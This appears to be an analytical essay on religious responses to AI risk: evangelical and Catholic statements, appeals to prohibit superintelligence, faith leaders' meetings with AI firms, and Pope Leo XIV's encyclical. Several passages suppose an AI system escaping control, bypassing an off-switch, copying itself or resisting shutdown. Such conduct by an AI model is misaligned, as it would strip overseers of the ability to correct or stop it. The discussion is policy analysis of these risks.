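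The argument about extinction reached a much wider public in September. *AI takeover*, in the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now, reports that a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Trump called the whole thing a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

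American evangelical media covered both sides. The Christian broadcaster CBN News reported the executives' warnings on 14 September in *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) and Trump's reply a day later in *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (2026). Russell Moore, a long-standing critic of Trump who had led the ERLC in 2019 and was now at Christianity Today, sided with the executives on this point. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), he asked why nobody seemed to care that the heads of the leading companies thought their systems were almost beyond human control.

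Other Christians blamed evangelicals for Trump's reaction. Munroe (2026), in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, quoted his post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and held evangelical voters responsible for putting him in a position to write it. Munroe reported the forecast less carefully than Evangelicals Now did. He attributed a 10% chance of destruction by the end of the decade to the heads of the top companies, whereas Evangelicals Now attributed a figure above 10% over ten years to one researcher.

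Munroe's accusation is about votes, but the 2025 letter deserves some criticism too. Its signers told Trump that he was "the world's leader now by Divine Providence" and that God had positioned him to manage the age of AI. They hoped that a president who believed this would seek advice, but he could just as easily conclude that he didn't need any.

Churchgoers in at least one congregation were also worried about AI. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told the Wall Street Journal that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. His church has about 150 members, so his account is weak evidence about evangelicals in general. Higgins (2026) nevertheless saw religious opposition as a new political risk for AI companies in *AI Has a God Problem*.

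Alabama Baptists went further than the national denomination had in 2023. Their messengers met in Trussville on 17 and 18 November and adopted a resolution on AI without changes, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). The newspaper lists the dangers as deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots. The resolution, which Yaffee quotes at length in *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026), defines AI broadly enough to include systems that take actions in the real world and affirms that AI is "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty".

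The Alabama messengers' most important request was that elected leaders and developers make sure the speed of development does not impair "our ability to understand, test, and govern these systems". Under this rule, a company that released a new model every three months would have to slow down if proper testing took six. Moore and Rodriguez, however, had told Trump that they did not want AI to slow. The passages that Yaffee quotes from the messengers never mention superintelligence, but their rule would apply to it.

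### Does providence rule out extinction?

Providence is the doctrine that God governs everything that happens. An evangelical could argue from it that AI cannot exterminate humanity, because God has a plan for history, human beings belong to that plan until Christ returns, and nothing they make can defeat it. The ERLC guide comes close to this argument when it states that God has "sovereign control over all things, including even the most advanced AI systems". But it concludes from this that Christians will find sufficient guidance in the Bible, not that humanity will survive.

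In Article 1, the 2019 signers insist that nobody should use technology to usurp human dominion. This prohibition would make little sense if they believed that God protects humanity from every loss of power. In Article 12 they deny that a machine could take humanity's place as the image of God, but this does not rule out extinction, since an AI system that killed everyone still would not bear that image.

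The signers also claim that nothing can thwart God's redemptive plan, which is harder to reconcile with human extinction. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians describes believers who are still alive when Christ returns, and many evangelicals take this as a promise that some people will survive until then. Christians who read the passage less literally can reply that God raises the dead, so even everyone's death would not defeat him.

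But the most literal reading of providence might rule out extinction without lowering the risk of catastrophes that leave survivors. Noah's flood left eight people alive, and in the Book of Revelation plagues kill a third of mankind. An engineered virus could kill seven billion people without contradicting any prophecy.

The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 is compatible even with AI ending the world, since if God will end the world in his own way, he could use a machine to do it. Hutchinson preached that AI has a place in the end times of Revelation, and told Higgins that as people hear more predictions of doom, they conclude that "the Bible must be right". Someone who sees each warning as a fulfilled prophecy may have less reason to prevent the disaster.

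Russell Moore distinguishes fear from danger more clearly than the official texts do. In a May 2024 column about chatbots, he adapted Psalm 23 and told Christians to "fear no evil". He then warned that they had to be ready for a very different future, and he was not sure they were. His September 2026 column is consistent with this, since he would not have needed to write it if he thought providence made AI harmless.

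Some evangelicals doubt that AI could end humanity, but the best-known reasons are not about providence. The conservative Christian broadcaster Steve Deace argues that machines only reflect the character of the people who make them, according to a summary of *The real AI danger is not godless machines but godless men* (2026). This is the familiar view that misuse is the real danger. It does not account for a system that does something its makers, whatever their character, tried to prevent.

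Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists in Britain about the threat from AI, and their views differed. John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, thought that human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, suspected that AI companies were calling for caution because their share prices looked shaky. That may be a reason to distrust the executives, but Merrifield also pointed out that people with no financial stake in the companies had raised the same alarm years earlier.

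David Watts, a biophysicist, rejected the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as a myth based on a materialist worldview. He noted that robots need electricity and that humans lived without it for millennia. However, far fewer people lived on Earth then, and today's population depends on electricity for water, food and medicine. Watts also expected rival superintelligences to destroy each other, but a war between them would probably kill a great many people too.

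Even with an absolute promise that humanity will survive, no one would know how, and it might be because people refused to build the dangerous machine. The letter to Trump borrows the phrase "such a time as this" from the Book of Esther, where Mordecai asks Queen Esther to plead with the king to spare the Jews. Mordecai is sure that deliverance will come from somewhere else if she stays silent, but he still treats her decision as urgent and warns that she and her family would then perish.

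In the Gospel of Matthew, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the Temple and invites him to jump, saying that Scripture promises angels will catch him. Jesus answers that people must not put God to the test. An evangelical who helped build an uncontrollable superintelligence, trusting that God would not let it kill everyone, would be accepting the devil's argument.

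## Religious signatories of appeals to restrict superintelligence

Johnnie Moore, who wrote to Trump with Samuel Rodriguez in May 2025, signed three more appeals over the next ten months. All three call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe and the public wants it. Their wording closely resembles a sentence in an appeal that a group of AI scientists, entrepreneurs, campaigners and one priest wrote in Rome in September 2025.

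### Fraternity in the age of AI, September 2025

The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity, convened the group for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity. St Peter's Basilica and a non-profit called Be Human also promoted the event, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025), and AI was the subject of one of 15 roundtables on 12 September. The journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated the AI group, and Paolo Benanti, the priest who developed algorethics, was its scientific coordinator.

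*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists 18 drafters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, leading AI scientists who warn about losing control of the technology. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, helped write the text in Rome, while Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari took part online. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025) is one drafter's account of the discussions, which were sometimes heated and ranged from the meaning of "superintelligence" to commas. It describes the drafters as "secular scientists, experts, entrepreneurs, activists, and lawyers".

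The group addressed *Fraternity in the age of AI*, which has eleven principles, to Pope Leo XIV, global leaders and all people of good will. The pope did not help write it, despite the Vatican setting.

| Principle | What the drafters want |
|---|---|
| Human life and dignity | No AI that threatens or diminishes human life, dignity or basic rights, and no devaluing of human intelligence |
| A tool, not an authority | Human control of AI, and a legal ban on building uncontrollable systems |
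| Accountability | Responsibility for people and organizations only, with no legal personhood or rights for AI |
| Life-and-death decisions | No such decisions by AI in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts |
| Safe and ethical development | Independent testing before release and throughout a system's life |
| Stewardship | No use of AI for domination, illegal wars of aggression, manipulation, social scoring or unwarranted mass surveillance |
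| Responsible design | Designs that avoid catastrophic effects, including through deception, delusion and addiction |
| No AI monopoly | No monopoly on the economic, medical, scientific and social benefits |
| No human devaluation | AI that helps people flourish and does not make humanity redundant |
| Ecological responsibility | Sustainable use of energy, water and rare minerals |
| No irresponsible global competition | No reckless race between companies or countries towards ever more powerful AI |

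The text doesn't mention God or the image of God, and it gives no argument for human dignity. Such a mixed group probably had to leave these out to reach agreement. Some of the principles are also too broad. Taken literally, the healthcare rule would forbid a device that uses AI to recognize a cardiac arrest and gives a shock before a doctor can arrive.

The drafters went further on enforcement than Pope Francis, who had asked for an AI treaty without proposing inspectors. They wanted a binding treaty and an independent oversight body "with enforcement powers". LeggeZero compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests it could inspect large AI laboratories. The drafters also claimed a right to live free of AI, which would, for example, let a patient insist on treatment without it.

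The appeal's drafters wrote of "threats to human welfare" and of a humanity made redundant, but they did not use the word "extinction". LeggeZero presents this restraint as a virtue. But people usually propose a ban like the drafters' when they fear something worse than redundancy.

### Benanti's case for waiting

The passage on superintelligence comes under the principle that AI must be a tool. Benanti makes the same case in his own article on superintelligence, where he also asks for sufficient oversight. The argument has four steps, though the drafters left the third one unstated:

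1. Only humans can be morally and legally responsible, so AI must remain under human control.
2. It is therefore wrong to build a system that nobody can control, and the law should forbid it.
3. Nobody has yet shown that people could control a superintelligence.
4. So nobody should develop one until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "clear and broad public consent".

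Someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably be harmless can still accept this argument, just as someone who expects a new drug to work can still want a trial. Tegmark illustrated the point by telling Religion News Service that a restaurant cannot sell a pasta dish until someone has checked that it is safe, but that no such rule applied to superintelligence.

Superintelligence differs from drugs and pasta because developers couldn't learn that it was safe simply by trying it. A drug company can give its product to fifty volunteers and stop if they fall ill, whereas the first clear sign that a superintelligence is uncontrollable might come after it has escaped. This strengthens the case for waiting, but also means the wait could be very long.

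The condition about public consent does not follow from the first three steps, so it needs a different defence. Even if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly, those owners might gain more power than any government, and most other people might lose their jobs. It seems reasonable for the public to have a say in that. Benanti is not hostile to new technology in general, and in the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI* he compares the present moment to the Renaissance.

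Neither Benanti nor the other drafters specify how much agreement counts as a consensus. If 80% of experts considered a project safe and 20% thought it might kill everyone, an optimist could call that broad agreement, but most people would not board a plane if 20% of experts thought it might crash.

### Two statements in October 2025

On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. These conditions are nearly the same as two in the September text, which Tegmark also helped draft. The statement omits that text's treaty, inspectors and other ten principles.

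The appeal's introductory note lists "potential human extinction" among the concerns, after unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity. People can sign the sentence below the note without believing that extinction is likely. The appeal now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names three religious signatories:

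- Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University
- Johnnie Moore, the president of the Congress of Christian Leaders
- Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals

Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and said they were unnecessary because controllable tools could cure diseases. Kim made a milder objection, to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". Someone could share that objection while hoping that a careful company would succeed in building superintelligence.

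The organizers described the demand differently. Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. Russell's description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though the prohibition would end once the conditions were met.

They also used two definitions of superintelligence. The introductory note defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of such tasks would therefore be banned under the press release's definition but not the note's. This difference would matter much more in a law than in an open letter.

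Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The 64% is better evidence of public opposition than the 5%, from which Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The other 95% must include people with no opinion and people who would be satisfied with modest rules.

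On the same day, Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint statement in Rome at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, and Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates it to 23 October. Moore and Kim signed this statement too. The other signatories included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish media project 18Forty, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Israel, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, which promotes harmony between science and Christian faith.

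These leaders made religious claims that the scientists had left out in September. They based human dignity on the creation of all people "in the image and likeness of our Creator", and they refused to worship AI whatever it achieves. Their "collective moral red line" is that "we must not develop superintelligence until we agree it is safe", controllable and wanted by the broader public. They also quoted the Rome Call's tests of true progress, but the Call would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

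The word "we" weakens the red line a little, because it replaces scientific consensus with the agreement of people the signers do not identify. Most of the rest of the text is about existing systems, which the signers believe weaken human judgement, discriminate against vulnerable people and handle complex questions badly.

### Two declarations in 2026

A secular coalition that includes trade unions and child safety groups released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Religious leaders are a small minority of those who endorsed it. Its clause on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word, but the declaration adds engineering rules that an inspector could check. It requires powerful systems to have an off-switch and prohibits designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.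 If it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, the declaration requires independent overseers to review the project before development starts.

Meredith Whittaker, who in 2020 described the Rome Call as a possible "trap of ethics-washing", endorsed this declaration. The declaration also calls for legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm, neither of which was in the Rome Call.

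In July the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the initiative to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and an existing assembly of laureates. Pugwash, a scientists' organization that opposes nuclear weapons, was also a partner, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. About 200 people took part, including 30 laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, as did leaders of several religions.

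The Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), ends with the sentence "Our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake." It addresses recursive self-improvement, a way of reaching superintelligence, though it doesn't use the word "superintelligence". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, perhaps faster than people can follow. The Assembly's participants wanted no organization to start a fully automated process of this kind without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it.

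This rule is more precise than the call for scientific consensus, but a company could more easily appear to comply with it. The company could install an off-switch, believe that it works, and find out too late that its system had learned to bypass the switch. The participants also asked governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" through verification and evaluations. A slowdown is less than a pause, though nobody could coordinate a pause without such mechanisms.

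The nuclear demands were firmer: no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch, and a treaty should forbid the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar general for Rome, insisted that no machine or algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions on humanity's survival. In August, *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) reported that religious groups were still pressing for disarmament. In September, two Catholic AI experts said that AI leaders' calls for a slowdown were worth heeding (Christian, 2026, *Experts*).

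Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, told Religion Watch's sources that he valued the host because the pope can reach two billion people, while he himself might reach a million. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), however, quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments turn it into rules.

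### Who signed for an institution

A signature commits an institution only if the signer had the authority to commit it and meant to do so. A job title after a name usually just identifies the person. The campaign behind the October statement makes this distinction in *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, which has a separate template for people who sign on behalf of an organization. The March declaration is the clearest of these texts on this point because it lists organizations and individuals separately.

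| Person | What they signed | Did they commit a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Paolo Benanti | The September appeal and the October statement | No |
| Johnnie Moore | The October statement, the Jewish-Christian statement and the March declaration | Yes in March, when the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the text |
| Walter Kim | The same three as Moore | Not in March, when his association was missing from the list of organizations |
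| Kristine Torjesen | The Jewish-Christian statement | Yes, BioLogos |
| Marianna Richardson | The March declaration | Yes, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed it too |
| Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist in Rome | The March declaration | No |

Benanti's case has caused the most confusion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* linked him to the pope, Space Daily called him "the Vatican's AI expert", and LeggeZero described him as a former adviser to Pope Francis. Neither Francis nor Leo XIV signed any of these appeals. The Vatican hosted the July meeting, but the participants adopted the declaration.

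### Meetings with AI companies

While some religious leaders were asking AI companies to stop short of superintelligence, others were advising companies on their chatbots. In late March 2026, Anthropic hosted about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders at its headquarters for a two-day visit that included a private dinner with senior researchers, according to a Washington Post article in Business Report (2026). They discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving, and whether Claude could be a "child of God". Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest, came away thinking that the company was "growing something that they don't fully know what it's going to turn out as".

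Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Brian Green recalled in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* that some guests wondered whether the company wanted political allies. Green found the staff sincere, though the company could also have wanted allies. Two months later, at the Vatican, Leo XIV thanked Anthropic's Chris Olah for coming and accepted an "invitation to walk together" (Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*).

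A broader series of meetings, the Faith-AI Covenant, began in New York on 30 April. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized it with Precognition, a firm run by Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics. The alliance is based in Geneva. Faith leaders launched it in Abu Dhabi in 2018 to protect children online, according to Church Times' *United Arab Emirates hosts new interfaith group* (2018). IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* does not identify who paid for the meeting. Abu Dhabi is to host the final summit.

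Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met Baha'is, Sikhs, Hindus, Jews, Muslims, Buddhists and Christians of several denominations in New York. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Shields wants the process to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow, arguing that "Regulation can't keep up with this". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis warned that religious communities have different priorities.

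Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports a related criticism from an anthropologist, who warns that such outreach can favour some traditions and distort others. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". If the weights depend on membership, a religion with thirty million members would count for very little compared with one that has two billion.

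The accounts of these meetings cover how AI systems should treat people, not whether companies should build superintelligence. In an Associated Press article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the discussions take the technology as a given when "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all". The October signatories had raised that question six months earlier.

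### Could a prohibition work?

Critics of a prohibition say that nobody could enforce it. At a webinar in June 2026, one panellist called this an "inevitability myth" and pointed out that humanity had declined to clone people, partly because of the Holy See's moral influence (G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and Faith*). The example shows that restraint is possible, but human cloning was much easier to give up than superintelligence because it would have given no country a military advantage and few companies a profit.

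Very large data centres are hard to hide, but a better algorithm might do the same work in a small one, which inspectors could miss. Clarke reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. This is encouraging because many of the people a prohibition would restrain want the means to slow down, but it also suggests that those means do not exist yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* argues that a statement can oppose building something without proposing a particular policy, which is fair, though somebody will eventually have to propose one.

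A related worry is that a country that obeyed a prohibition would lose out to rivals that did not. The September drafters wanted a treaty binding everyone, while the October statement does not mention countries. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers, in which case a rival that built one would gain nothing.

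Both sides could still build powerful tools up to the limit, so a country that obeyed it would give up only the last step. But nobody knows exactly where the limit is, so a careful country would probably stop well before it, while a reckless one would not.

Rumman Chowdhury, who was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the companies' religious outreach a distraction "at best" and said that at worst it diverts attention from what really matters. People often make the same complaint about warnings of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair to the October statement, which asks only for limits on superintelligence, but much less fair to the others. The September statement says that AI "is already causing significant harm" and asks companies to listen to the workers who prepare their data. Participants at the Jewish-Christian summit in Rome discussed child sexual abuse,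 cyberattacks and financial crime.

### The Future of Life Institute's money

The objection that religious leaders have been recruited to a secular campaign is harder to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute employs Will Jones to lead its work with religions. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes meetings that the institute hosted or supported in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Utah. It also describes the launch of Moore's letter to Trump at a conference where Tegmark and Moore shared a panel. With the institute's support, two other organizations started a programme to train pastors and imams on the risks of AI (Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025)).

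The Future of Life Institute also offered religious projects grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* required every applicant to propose "red lines", and gave the letter to Trump and the September appeal as examples. The winners include evangelical, Orthodox, Jewish, Hindu and Muslim projects. A coalition of Islamic scholars will use its grant to write a declaration.

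The institute says each group decides its own red lines, but it also referred applicants to its own position on AI so that they could check their "alignment" with it. An applicant that welcomed superintelligence would presumably have been rejected. Grantees may not spend the money on lobbying, as US law defines it.

The grants cannot explain the 2025 signatures, since the institute planned to choose the winners in May 2026. The institute did not invent the religious concern either, because *Antiqua et Nova* had already discussed human extinction in January 2025. Religious leaders can also agree with a secular campaign because they find it convincing, and Benanti helped write the September appeal. But the institute's involvement does explain why the same two conditions recur in texts by such different people. Because the four appeals contain almost the same sentence, they are not independent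 judgements. A declaration by Islamic scholars would be better evidence of what Muslims think if it reached conclusions that its funder had not suggested.

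## Magnifica Humanitas, the 2026 encyclical on AI

None of these appeals commits the Catholic Church, but Catholics owe religious assent to what a pope teaches in an encyclical. Leo XIV signed his first on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIII defended factory workers in *Rerum Novarum* during the Industrial Revolution, and Leo XIV wants to do something similar for people in the age of AI. The Vatican released the encyclical on 25 May.

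Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026) puts *Magnifica Humanitas* at roughly 42,000 words, but much of the encyclical is not about AI. Leo XIV spends two of its five chapters on the history and principles of Catholic social doctrine. He turns to AI itself only in paragraph 97, where he says he does not intend a comprehensive treatment. In the next paragraph he warns that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date. A Catholic who doubts one of his descriptions of the technology can therefore cite the pope's own caution.

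### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo builds the encyclical around two Bible stories. In Genesis, people build a city and a tower that will reach heaven, to "make a name" for themselves. Leo faults their pride, their disregard for God and a uniformity that left no room for differences (paragraph 7). In the other, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. He inspects the damage, calls the families together and gives each a section to repair (8).

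For Leo, the main choice is between these two ways of building, not between accepting and rejecting technology (9). Suppose a city wants software to assign school places. Under the Babel model, a company sells the city a finished system that nobody there is allowed to inspect. Under the Nehemiah model, parents and teachers help decide what counts as fair before anyone writes the code, and families can appeal the result.

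Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, that Leo's account of Babel doesn't quite match Genesis, where God scatters the builders because otherwise "nothing they plan to do will be impossible for them". Mowshowitz later accepted that Leo probably reads the story through Saint Augustine, whose two cities appear in paragraph 130. But the verse Leo leaves out is useful because it makes Babel a story about people whose powers are growing without limit, which is closer to what people fear about superintelligence than a lesson about pride is.

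The story of Nehemiah also has a limitation that Leo does not mention. If nineteen families finish their sections of the wall and the twentieth does not, the enemy comes in through the gap. AI companies may be in a similar position, because even if most of them are careful, that won't protect anyone if one releases a dangerous system.

### Private power

Leo writes that states used to direct much of innovation, but the main drivers are now private companies with more resources than many governments (5). These companies control the platforms, the data and the computing power, so they decide who gets access and on what terms (95). AI tends to increase the power of people who already have money, expertise and data (108).

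Leo applies the principle of subsidiarity to this problem. Earlier popes used it mainly to protect families and associations from the state. Leo argues that in the digital world the highest level is "not the State" but the big technology companies, and that they must not impose their decisions from above (71). He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal.

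Catholic teaching holds that God meant the earth's goods for everyone, and Leo also extends this to patents, algorithms and data (67). For example, a company that trained a diagnostic program on scans from hospitals in a poor country could not treat the program as purely its own business. Leo calls the collection of health data from such countries, often under the pretext of aid, a new form of colonialism (178).

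Leo also worries that software that sorts people can hide injustice behind an appearance of objectivity, and that compassion and mercy then disappear (103). Mowshowitz replied that strict rules often help the poor, who lack connections. His example was American colleges that stopped using the SAT, a standard admissions test, in the name of equality, although he thinks poor applicants do better with it. This is a good argument against relying on officials' kindness, but a student can see an SAT score and knows roughly what it measures, which is not true of a secret formula.

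### Systems that nobody fully understands

In paragraph 98, which even his critics admire, Leo writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". The developers of a large language model choose the data and the training method, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody picks one by one, the way an engineer chooses each beam of a bridge. Leo concludes that the inner workings of these systems are still largely unknown, and he calls for more research as well as moral and spiritual discernment.

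Leo could have added that developers who do not know how a system works cannot be sure what it will do in a new situation, which is one of the main reasons for fearing loss of control. He is more concerned with who answers for the results, and says that somebody must be able to justify each decision, correct it and repair the harm (105).

Mowshowitz considers this impossible with AI, as it would be with a human mind, and thinks Leo has in effect prohibited such decisions without admitting it. That reading seems too strict. A bank manager cannot explain what happens in her brain when she refuses a loan, but she can give reasons, hear an appeal and change her mind. A bank could require an employee to do the same for decisions made by its software.

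Leo also defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" (106). This phrase is about use, so it would support a hospital that waits a year before letting a program read its X-rays, but it would not delay a company training a more powerful model. In paragraph 107 he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which could cover that company too. But he sets no limit on what anyone may build, whereas the signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence had asked for one.

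### Why alignment is not enough

Leo is the first pope to discuss alignment in an encyclical. He thinks it leaves out a question about power, though he does not reject it. Someone has to choose the human values that a system is aligned with. If a few companies do this in private, their moral vision becomes "the invisible infrastructure of these systems" (107). He thinks making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. He wants the ethical frameworks debated openly and judged by shared standards of social justice.

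A hundred million people might ask the same chatbot whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. Its makers may have trained it to put either the user's wellbeing or family duty first. Either priority is defensible, but a small team in California would be nudging a hundred million families in the same direction, and most of those families would never know that anyone had made the choice.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom praised this paragraph for its emphasis on democratic involvement and the possibility of slowing or halting AI development. Mowshowitz was much less impressed. He expected "communities" to mean the usual organized groups, each able to obstruct, and expected this to mostly delay useful applications.

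Leo's argument is sound but incomplete. People who disagree about abortion or property may have trouble finding "shared standards of social justice." Like Benanti's algorethics, the argument also addresses which values people choose for an AI system, but not the risk that the system might not follow them.

### Disarming AI

Leo sums up his position with the word "disarm". In paragraph 110 he describes an "armed" competition that is economic and cognitive as well as military, a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. Disarming AI, for him, means freeing it from this competition and from monopolies, and denying that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. He calls regulation alone "insufficient". He wants to prevent AI "from dominating humanity" without abolishing it.

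Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, said at the launch that he had deliberately chosen a strong word. He compared his demand with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

The comparison with disarmament is less helpful in practice. Governments that disarm can count their warheads and dismantle them in front of inspectors. Leo does not identify anything similar for AI, such as a size of data centre or a type of system that countries should give up. A company director who wanted to obey paragraph 110 would have trouble deciding what to do.

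Two of its aims may also conflict. Splitting the leading AI company into four would make power less concentrated but add three competitors to the race. Leo's wish for AI to be "accessible" raises a similar problem, because a model that anyone can download is also available to terrorists. Strong rules for every company could reduce both problems, so it is especially unfortunate that he says so little about what the rules should be.

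### What machines lack

Leo bases human dignity on the image of God, so dignity does not depend even on good behaviour (50). He calls the idea that people must earn their worth "particularly insidious" because it gives more value to more efficient people (51).

In paragraph 99 he writes that machines imitate some functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed, but have no experiences, body or conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not understand what they produce. He describes what people call learning in a machine as "statistical adaptation". This distinction between human and machine intelligence largely repeats the one in *Antiqua et Nova*.

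Haggstrom noticed that this list of what does not go on inside AI systems is in tension with the paragraph before it, where Leo says that nobody knows what goes on inside them. Some items on the list are safe enough, since anyone can tell that a chatbot has no body or childhood without looking inside it. The claims about understanding and pain are harder to defend because they depend on what happens inside. Mowshowitz complained that Leo mostly asserts them without argument. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the whole encyclical "a punt of the highest order" because it treats the denial of AI cognition as an axiom.

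Anthropic's Chris Olah gently disagreed with Leo at the launch. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, reported signs of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but said he did not know what this meant. He and Leo could both be right, because a state could make a model act as if it were afraid without the model feeling anything. However, Olah asked the Church to keep studying whether models have feelings, while Leo had already given an answer in the encyclical.

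Leo also worries about how imitation affects people. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may know that it is a machine, but he thinks there is a greater danger that they will gradually lose the desire for real relationships (100). This warning would hold even if he were wrong about machine feelings.

### Transhumanism and human limits

According to Leo, transhumanism and posthumanism form the ideological background in some centres of technological power (115). Much of this seems speculative to him, including the posthumanist idea that humans will merge with machines and enter a new stage of evolution, but he thinks it already influences political and economic choices (116).

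His main objection is about equality. If people treat humans as something to perfect or surpass, they can more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy, and then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest (117). Mowshowitz mocked this as an argument against making anyone better at anything. He was also struck that a pope, who promises eternal life, would claim that finitude does not diminish us (122).

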